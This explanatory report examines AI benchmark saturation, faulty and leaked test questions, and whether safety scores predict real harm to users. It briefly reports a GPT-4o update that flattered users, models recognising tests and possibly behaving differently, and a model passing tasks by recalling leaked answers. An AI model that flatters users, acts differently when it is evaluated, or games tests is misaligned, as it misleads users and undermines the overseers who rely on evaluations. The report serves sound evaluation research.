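# Benchmark saturation and whether AI evaluations track harm to users

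## What a safety score measures, and what happens to users

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The models discussed here are large language models, which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A test item may be a multiple-choice question with one right answer, or a message from an imaginary user that the model replies to. Safety benchmarks cover dangerous or delicate messages, such as one asking for help with a weapon or one from someone thinking of suicide. The best models now score close to 100% on several of these benchmarks, but their users still get replies that experts consider wrong or unsafe. A near-perfect score therefore does not show how much harm a model does once the public uses it.

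### Who runs the tests, and when

Developers test their own models and publish the results in reports usually called system cards or model cards. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 such reports from large developers. Independent evaluators and companies that build products on another firm's model also run benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency, intends the guidance it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for all three groups. It recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but concedes that they cannot serve every purpose.

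Most of this testing happens in the weeks before a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's routine at that time. Staff ran a candidate model through "offline" evaluations, which use stored sets of prompts and involve no users, and treated the scores as a proxy for the model's usefulness. Experts on the staff also spent time talking to it. Safety evaluations could block the launch, and the most advanced models also went through red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points. Finally, the company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and habits. OpenAI published this account after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had generally looked good in offline evaluations but flattered users.

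Companies and governments base some highly consequential release decisions partly on safety scores, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

### What a grader does

A program can score multiple-choice answers by comparing them with a key, but free text needs a grader. The grader may be a person, but is often another language model working from a rubric, a written set of criteria for each grade. In the safety tests that accompanied an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, OpenAI had grading models check that a reply was "not_unsafe", meaning it contained nothing the company's policies disallow. Such a grader checks a text against a policy and has no information about what any reader did afterward.

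Graders also make mistakes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for a small test about teenagers' mental health. The grading model agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items, though the sample is too small to estimate the error rate precisely. They disagreed mostly where the expert saw a meaning beyond the explicit wording. This weakness matters in a mental health test because people may only hint at what is wrong.

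### What saturation means

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart by their scores. If one model scores 99.1% on a set of 1,000 items and another scores 99.2%, they differ by one reply, and a grading error or a second run could reverse their order.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the leading models' scores are both close together and near the ceiling. They call it stagnated if the scores cluster lower, at 40% for example, because a later generation of models may well spread out again. Developers retire saturated tests. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card that its standard test of disallowed content "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety.

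### Capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks

A capability benchmark measures what a model can do, such as solving equations or repairing software, while a safety benchmark measures its potential to cause harm, which requires someone to decide first what counts as harm. Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference with OpenAI's GPT-5 and the much older GPT-2. GPT-5 writes more coherently and knows far more, so it does better in any capability comparison. But it may do worse on safety, because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

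Capability tests and safety tests sometimes overlap. A test of whether a model has the skills for a cyberattack measures a capability, although developers run it for safety reasons. The tests that matter most for ordinary users instead measure how a model tends to behave when someone raises a risky or painful subject.

Saturation also means different things for capability and safety benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a capability benchmark is a valid test of its task, a saturated score can mean that the task is solved, which is good news. The same may hold for a safety benchmark, but its few remaining failures are the main concern. If 1% of replies to people in crisis are wrong, a million such messages produce 10,000 wrong replies. It is usually unclear whether the error rate measured in a test would be the same in use.

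A safety score can mislead in another way, because a model that refuses every request never writes anything dangerous and would get full marks. Developers therefore also measure over-refusal, which means refusing requests that were safe to answer. A nurse asking about overdose thresholds and a student researching suicide prevention both need an answer.

### From the prompt to the harm

A person might open a chatbot late one evening to complain about work, be talking about loneliness an hour later, and some time after that write that it would be easier not to wake up tomorrow. Whether the person comes to harm depends on what they write, how the model replies, and what they do in response.

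A benchmark replaces the first link with a test prompt and records the second. How well the prompt stands in for the first link matters a great deal, as Anthropic's figures for its late-2025 models illustrate. The company tested how the models replied to a single message about suicide or self-harm, how they behaved over a longer conversation, and how they continued real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button. The table gives the share of cases in which each model responded appropriately. The first row covers only messages with a clear risk.

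| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

On single messages, the three models score within 1.5 percentage points of each other. Over a longer conversation, the older model is 30 points behind the best, and an evaluator who saw only the first row would have had little reason to suspect the gap. The rows differ in more than length. The longer test set a higher standard by also checking whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing. The real conversations came from older models that had sometimes handled them badly, so the last row measures how well a model recovers from a bad start rather than how it would handle an ordinary conversation.

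Yet 143 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges. In the evening described above, the last message might look like a figure of speech if read alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests for this problem, in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent but the whole conversation can.

Even when a test prompt is realistic, a user might get a different reply. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. The tested model may also lack parts of the finished product. OpenAI runs the safety tests in that system card without the finished product's safeguards, and Anthropic ran its tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before a conversation on the company's website. The website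 also has a separate program that looks for signs of suicidal thinking and displays a banner with helplines. Testing the model without these additions makes sense for a developer who wants to know its underlying tendencies, but the public does not use the model in that form. When Anthropic tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on its website in 2026, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's behaviour.

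A safety benchmark stops at the model's reply, so it doesn't record what the person does next. They may act on the reply, close the laptop, ask another chatbot the same question, or call a relative. This report therefore uses "unsafe output" for a reply that a grader judges to break a safety rule, and "harm" for something bad that happens to someone.

Unsafe outputs and harm to users can each occur without the other. A novelist who obtains a forbidden detail for a chapter has received an unsafe output, but perhaps nobody is worse off. A model might also send a lonely user kind replies for weeks, each of which would pass the safety test, while the user gradually stops talking to anyone else. A refusal can do harm too, if it leads a frightened person to stop asking for help. Unsafe outputs still matter because they are one route to harm, and the one that a developer can most easily observe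 and correct. But counting them does not show how many people were hurt, and the ratio between the two probably varies a good deal by subject.

Yu and colleagues call a benchmark's safety score a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because its designers turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the replies to a number. In their example, halving a toxicity score need not halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to events outside the test. Scores also tend to omit severity. Safety engineers consider both how likely an event is and how bad it would be, but 166 of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on a pass rate, which can count a tasteless joke and a usable suicide method as one failure each.

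Some methods do examine what happens when people use a model. Field-testing studies a system and its effects in the setting where people use it, and "human uplift" studies measure whether access to a model makes people better at a task than they would be with, say, an internet search. Both require time and human participants, which benchmarks do not. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a system's test results before release and its behaviour in the world, and they conclude that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict that behaviour. They argue that to understand the risk, researchers have to examine how different users interact with a deployed system and what consequences result.

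### Two separate questions

Any safety test can be judged on whether its scores still distinguish between models and whether models with better scores do less harm in use. The second is a question of predictive validity, which is how well a test score predicts later measurements in use.

A safety benchmark that distinguishes between models does not necessarily track harm to users. A collection of bizarre trick prompts might spread the leading models' scores evenly between 20% and 80% but have no bearing on harm, because no real user writes anything like them. Conversely, a test of blunt requests for suicide methods might be unable to rank current models because they all pass it, but still have some value as an alarm. The danger is real, and a sudden drop to 90% would be a good reason to stop a release.

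When a benchmark is saturated, models all score about the same, so researchers have very little variation to use in checking whether the score predicts harm. A harder test separates the models again, but it does not establish that the differences in score matter to users.

### Four ways of measuring

Developers have four main ways to estimate how a model will treat its users, and the approaches differ above all in what they sample.

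A *fixed benchmark* samples the situations its designers thought of and wrote down or collected. These situations mostly involve familiar dangers. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only kinds of risk that were already known and defined.

A *challenge set* consists of cases chosen because models do badly on them. These are often observed failures, in which a deployed model gave a real user a response judged wrong or unsafe. OpenAI built the main safety tests for GPT-6 Astra around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Anthropic's test with real conversations about suicide and self-harm is also a challenge set. The model continues a past conversation, as it would in a replay, but the conversations are far from ordinary.

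In a *replay*, a new model writes the next response in a sample of ordinary past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled uniformly from the eligible recent traffic of an earlier OpenAI model, after removing information that could identify users. Because the conversations were not chosen for difficulty, the share of bad responses can be used to estimate directly how common they will be after release.

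*Measurement after release* samples production traffic, the conversations real users have with the deployed model. Williams and colleagues applied the same graders to this traffic after a model's release to check how accurate their forecasts had been. This is the only one of the four methods in which users are reacting to the model under study, and the only one that comes too late to prevent the first failures.

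Safety figures from different samples measure different things, even for the same model. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour in 92% of more than 1,000 mental health conversations deliberately selected to be challenging. It also estimated that the update had cut the rate of non-compliant responses on that subject by 65% in recent production traffic, which reflects everyday use. Both figures describe the model's responses, so neither measures how many people came to less harm.

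## How to tell whether a benchmark is saturated

Researchers have no agreed rule for deciding whether small gaps between scores are meaningful, such as when five models score between 96% and 97% on the same test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares how 56 benchmarks rank models, uses the gap between the best model and the median one, and excludes four benchmarks where that gap was below 0.05 on a normalised scale. This rule can miss a tie at the top, because the gap is wide whenever the median model scores much lower than the best one, even if the leading models' scores are too close to choose between them.

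Akhtar and colleagues compare only the best models. They calculate their saturation index from just public leaderboard scores and the number of test questions.

### The saturation index

The calculation has four steps, with scores written as fractions between 0 and 1.

1. Subtract the fifth-best score, s₅, from the best, s₁.
2. Estimate how far that gap could vary by chance. For a test with n questions, the textbook standard error of a score s is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with a smaller "effective size", m = n^0.5, which is the square root of n. The standard error of the gap is then √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m).
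3. Divide the gap by its standard error. The result, R, compares the spread among the leaders with the noise in the measurement.
4. Compute exp(−R²). This is the index. It equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap outgrows the noise.

The choice of five models is a compromise. Akhtar and colleagues found that most benchmarks had scores for about five to seven recent, strong models. Using fewer made the result unstable, and using more risked including outdated ones.

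Suppose the best model scores 0.97 and the fifth scores 0.96 on a test of 10,000 questions. The gap is 0.01 and the effective size is 100. The standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03/100 + 0.96 × 0.04/100), or about 0.026, so R is about 0.38 and the index is about 0.86.

Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above). The example falls in the high bin, which suggests that the test has lost most of its ability to distinguish between the top models.

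### How much depends on the exponent

A gap of one percentage point on 10,000 questions is 100 questions, which would be statistically significant under an ordinary test. The index is high only because step 2 reduces the 10,000 questions to an effective sample size of 100. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 as the default exponent, and other values give very different results for the same two scores.

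| Exponent | Effective size | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.04 | above 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.026 | 0.38 | 0.86 | High |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0026 | 3.85 | below 0.000001 | Very low |

Shrinking n keeps the largest benchmarks from almost always looking unsaturated. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using the full n would give the largest ones tiny standard errors. There is also some reason to distrust the textbook formula, because it covers only the chance involved in which questions are in the test. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that the choice of prompt, leaked questions and small differences in procedure can each shift a score by as much as the gap between two leading models. A larger test does not remove those errors. These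 are reasons to shrink n, but they do not justify using its square root in particular.

Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect on their own 60 benchmarks. When they changed the exponent from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of them (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. With an exponent of 0, 23.3% did. Using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48.3% in the same bin. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring bin, and the order of the benchmarks changed much less than their bins did. The rank correlation between the results for exponents 0.5 and 1 was 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order.

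The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how crowded two benchmarks are at the top, but poor for deciding whether a single benchmark has passed a saturation threshold. The bins also do not match the usual 95% significance test. Akhtar and colleagues treat the leaders as indistinguishable if R is below 1.96, which corresponds to an index above roughly 0.02. By that standard, even most of the "low saturation" bin covers benchmarks that cannot separate the first model from the fifth.

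Evaluators who have the individual answers can judge saturation better than a formula based on totals allows. The standard error above treats the models as if they took different tests, but they all answered the same questions. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a simple question-by-question check on a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve models tested got 143 questions right and none got 5 others right, so those 148 questions, 36.5% of the benchmark, cannot separate any pair of them. A band of 134 questions, about a third of the benchmark, supplied 68.9% of the evidence that distinguished the models. A benchmark can therefore have far fewer questions that help compare models than its total suggests.

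Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Saturation and stagnation

The index measures whether the leading models have similar scores, but not how close those scores are to perfect. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model always counts as being at the ceiling. A high index can therefore mean either saturation or stagnation, and their worked cases include both.

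| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | Very high |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | Very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | High |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Low |

On Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, the five leaders scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so the test was saturated. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, the leaders clustered at about 79%. This is stagnation rather than saturation, even though LiveBench has the higher index. The same gap between scores produces a higher index when the scores are near 50%, because chance variation is greatest there. In the earlier example, changing the two scores from 0.97 and 0.96 to 0.51 and 0.50 would raise the index from 0.86 to 0.98. The index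 can therefore identify saturation only when read together with the top score.

In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as a benchmark on which progress stalled until a new kind of system did much better. It is now saturated. Ten models share the top score of 98.5% in *Results*, the score table published by the puzzles' maker, ARC Prize.

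Other plateaus may be permanent. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that every task has a "reliability ceiling" that no model can exceed, however large. The ceiling is I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. An arithmetic problem has a ceiling of 1 because the question determines the answer, while a request for a poem or for advice to a stranger has a ceiling below 1 because it leaves the right output uncertain. Some of the shortfall comes from missing facts that a user or a database could supply, and the rest comes from differences in taste or judgement that no extra information can settle.

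Majumdar applied the saturation index to four types of task to look for such ceilings. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks were highly saturated, mostly with top scores well below the maximum. Scores on Natural Questions and QuAC, two sets of relatively ambiguous questions, had also levelled off well below the maximum. This pattern fits the theory, but it would look the same if current models were mediocre writers or if the graders were inconsistent. It still gives evaluators a reason not to assume that a score stuck at 80% can rise by another 20 points.

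### What 60 benchmarks had in common

To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues collected text-based tests with clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards. Tests taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each test. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above, and 14 of those reached 0.9. These counts were calculated with the default exponent. An exponent of 1 would lower every benchmark's index, except where the first and fifth models tied exactly.

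Age had a weaker effect than the paper's summary suggests. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but the trend was not statistically significant. However, age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included all the properties. The researchers suggest that differences between models shrink as developers keep optimising for the same fixed test, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. Once they allowed for age, they found that heavily cited benchmarks were not significantly more saturated than obscure ones.

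The other consistent predictor was size, with larger tests less saturated. This result is partly built into the method, because the formula includes the number of questions. If two benchmarks have the same scores, the larger one always gets the lower index. Using more questions is still good advice, because it makes small differences easier to detect.

Several common safeguards made no measurable difference. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, which is surprising because developers can't easily train on unpublished questions. But the comparison included only four private benchmarks in one version of the paper and eight in the conference version. With so few, the study could not have detected even a substantial benefit from secrecy, so the result is weak grounds for publishing test questions. The comparison of formats was better balanced, with 28 benchmarks that had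 closed answers, such as multiple choice, and 31 that had free-form answers. The two groups were of similar age and showed no meaningful difference in saturation. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49.

Benchmarks written by experts did hold up better than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, but the crowdsourced tests were older overall, so age may explain part of the difference. The paper also lists ARC-AGI among its examples of durable expert-made tests that remain unsaturated, but in addition to the ten-way tie on the first version, the five best models on the second version now score between 93.8% and 95.8%.

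Only one of the 60 benchmarks, AIR-Bench 2024, is dedicated to safety. Its risk categories come from government regulations and company policies. Two others are related: TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and RewardBench tests the models that score other models' replies during training. Developers' in-house safety tests, such as the disallowed-content test that became too easy for OpenAI's models, could not have qualified because they have no public leaderboard. The finding that about half of benchmarks are saturated therefore mainly describes capability tests, and the share among safety tests could be higher or lower.

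### Faulty and leaked questions

A score can also stop rising because of errors in the test. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that gets everything right will score 95%. A model that scores 99% on the same test must have reproduced some of the errors, perhaps because it saw the key during training. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including wrong answers, leaks and ambiguous questions.

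OpenAI has examined two programming benchmarks and shown how large the effect can be. The first, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. OpenAI selected these in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the repair, and writes a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies hidden tests from the original repair.

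By early 2026 progress had slowed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

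- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes over details that the description never mentioned. One test required a function with the exact name `get_annotation`, so a fix that worked perfectly but used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description had not asked for. One came from a repair of three separate faults, but the description covered only one of them.
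- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked because they were hard for its model. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed only those tasks would score about 84%, three points above the best score at the time. Faulty tests may therefore account for most of the 19 points between that best score and 100%.

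The leaks, by contrast, pushed scores up. OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of certain tasks or their official solutions. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce a task's description and fix from its identification number alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

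OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first marked 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated them under a researcher's supervision, and the researcher judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

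If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no others would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed many broken tasks too. It could have done so without cheating, because some tests checked too little and a partial fix could pass them. Engineers chose such weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. The auditors also found overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading task descriptions. Even a legitimate pass does not show that a project's maintainers would accept the code, a gap that the evaluation group METR has studied.

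Overly strict tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so the two faults can cancel out in the total. No formula based on leaderboard scores can detect them, so someone has to examine the questions. OpenAI's first audit suggests starting with the questions that strong models keep failing and those they pass but should not be able to.

### The pace in late 2026

An evaluator may have only months before a benchmark saturates, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, Claude Opus 5 had the best score in ARC Prize's table, at 30.16%. GPT-6 reached 99.95% in early September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% on November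 17. The five best models now score between 97.46% and 100%.

Those scores depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it decides to keep. The other uses features designed by the model's developer, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the developer's. The table of results does not label the setup, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the score with the developer's. The table lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, while *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, published by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, gives its score with the standard setup as 79%. ARC-AGI-3 is thus close to saturation when models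 use their developers' features, but scores with the standard setup can still rise.

Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created it in response to saturation, and according to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed its 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects. When the test launched in early 2025, Scale AI reported that models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools. The test's makers also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. Models can still improve on both versions, although the index of 0.22 in the earlier table describes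 an older group of models.

### Mastery or lost resolution

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself. It is good news if the models have mastered the task, but a problem if scores converge because the test is too small, too easy or too narrow to show differences that still exist. For example, the leading models may differ in how well they handle unusual wording or how reliably they recognise their own uncertainty.

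Increasing a test's resolution can show whether models have mastered the task or the test can no longer distinguish them. The paper's recommendations would do this by adding questions, making them harder, reporting each subskill separately, and measuring something besides accuracy. If the leading models stay level and near the ceiling on fresh questions of the same kind, they have probably mastered the task. If they spread out or their scores drop, the original test had lost its resolution. The questions need checking for faults first. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation on a test with known faults as the worst case, because people may wrongly conclude that a question about a model's abilities is settled. Math-500 has a documented leak, so its scores of 98% and 99% cannot establish mastery without a fresh set of problems.

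ARC-AGI-3 offers better evidence because it also measures how many actions a player needs to complete each level. ARC Prize recorded this number for about 500 members of the public. GPT-6 Astra, run with its developer's setup, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it has probably mastered these games. The result is weaker evidence about other tasks. ARC Prize does not regard it as proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside them.

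The same check works for safety tests. It showed that high scores on single messages in Anthropic's suicide and self-harm tests were not a sign of mastery. Models that scored almost the same on those messages scored far apart on longer conversations, which the company also graded more strictly.

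## How to check whether a score predicts harm

Anthropic's tests with longer conversations are more informative than its single-message tests, but researchers cannot tell from the scores alone whether people who used the better-scoring models came to less harm. To find out, they have to compare the scores with events outside the test.

### Why a proxy needs checking

Drug researchers face the same problem. Their trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or a laboratory value, instead of what matters to patients, such as survival. This saves time because a surrogate may change within weeks, while a difference in deaths may take years to appear. But a drug can improve the surrogate and leave patients no better off, or worse off. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the late 1980s, researchers gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats,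 which had predicted sudden death in earlier patients. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who took a placebo.

A safety score is also a surrogate, and a trial in Kenya shows how far an AI system's effect on a surrogate can differ from its effect on patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI assistant. Clinical officers treat patients after a three-year diploma. The assistant gave them advice as they wrote their notes. Experts then rated the records of 2,000 consultations. By their ratings, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the assistant as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71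 times as high.

The patients' results were much less clear. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the assistant, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

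How the officers used the advice may be part of the explanation. Experts examined 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases, and the experts thought the officers' decision to follow or ignore it was justified in 28.4%. A test of the assistant's output would have measured only the first of these figures.

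### The procedure

Suppose a developer tests whether chatbots recognise medical emergencies, and a new model scores higher than the old one. Checking whether that score predicts harm takes four steps.

1. Name the harm. "Unsafe medical advice" describes what the model wrote. A harm would be that a user with an emergency reaches hospital late because of the chatbot's reply. The definition should also state which users count and over what period.
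2. Choose an outcome that someone measures independently of the test. If one grading model scores the test and later judges the real conversations, its blind spots will affect both results and make them agree too well. Hospital records and follow-up interviews do not share those blind spots.
3. Freeze the prediction. Before release, the developer writes down how much rarer late arrivals should be with the new model, and what result would count against the test. Otherwise it is too easy to search the data afterwards for some outcome that moved in the right direction.
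4. Compare after release. The two models need similar users, ideally through random assignment, because a model with older or sicker users will look more harmful than it is. A group without a chatbot would show whether either model beats an internet search.

The last step requires a large sample when the harm is rare. In the Kenya trial, only 31 patients in the main analysis died or went into hospital, and later simulations suggested that researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have checked forecasts after release, but they forecast the rate of bad replies, which is far easier to measure than harm.

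Testing whether higher-scoring models do less harm requires enough models as well as enough users, because each model supplies only one data point, however many people use it. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Researchers cannot ethically measure some outcomes. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want to know how much a model increases a person's ability to do something terrible, such as making a biological weapon. Researchers can only give volunteers a safe substitute task. The paper proposes accepting a substitute only once it has predicted performance on similar but distinct tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25 on data not used to fit the prediction. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that another accounts for. A substitute could pass this standard, equivalent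 to a correlation of 0.5, and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to register their plans before collecting data and to stop treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety, because a small study can miss a real difference. They recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter.

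New models appear faster than anyone can run trials with people, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using results from older models to forecast how people will perform with a new one. They propose the regression U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + …, where U is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, and each BM is a benchmark score. A new model's scores would then give an estimate of U, and researchers would run human trials as spot checks or to follow up a worrying forecast. The regression would need trial results for many models, and the paper describes such trials as scarce. A saturated benchmark would add almost nothing to the forecast.

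### What benchmark designers do now

Few safety benchmarks connect their scores to anything outside the test. Yu and colleagues name MEDFAIR as an exception among the 210 they reviewed because it links measures of fairness to established measures of clinical performance. Only 79 of the benchmarks (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

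81% of the benchmarks test only known risks, and 79% rely mainly or wholly on a pass rate. Only 36 grade harms by severity, and 14 of those justify their grades with earlier research, industry standards or companies' usage policies. The others rely on the designers' own judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. Nearly all the benchmarks (198) acknowledge some uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer.

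The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative trends. They audited how the benchmarks were designed, not how well any score predicts harm. A benchmark with carefully justified grades might not predict harm at all, while a crude pass rate on familiar dangers might predict it quite well if those dangers cause most of the harm. The reviewers did find that most designers have not supplied the information needed to check. For instance, a score that ignores severity cannot predict whether a model will cause a few grave injuries or many trivial ones. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting failure rates by how often each subject comes up in real conversations. The scores would then better reflect what users are exposed to, but they still wouldn't measure harm.

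### Comparing safety tests with each other

An easier check is whether tests meant to measure the same thing give similar results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. The study ran the benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. The three benchmarks with the broadest coverage ranked the same 18 models differently.

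A correlation between two benchmarks can be misleading when it is based on only a few models. R-Judge tests how well a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and AgentHarm measures whether an agent complies with harmful requests. The correlation between their scores was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested that models better at recognising unsafe behaviour were worse at refusing harmful requests, but it was +0.02 across 18 models.

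R-Judge and AgentHarm scores have a correlation near zero across those 18 models, which limits how well both can predict the same harm. When two measures are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with any third quantity cannot sum to more than 1. If the two tests predicted the same harm equally well, neither's correlation with it could exceed about 0.71. They may predict different harms, in which case a developer who uses one in place of the other will be measuring the wrong risk.

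R-Judge also has a scoring problem. Its main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree and the program can't. The program scores this well because it catches every unsafe record and its labels are right slightly more than half the time, since the score implies that about 53% of the records are unsafe.

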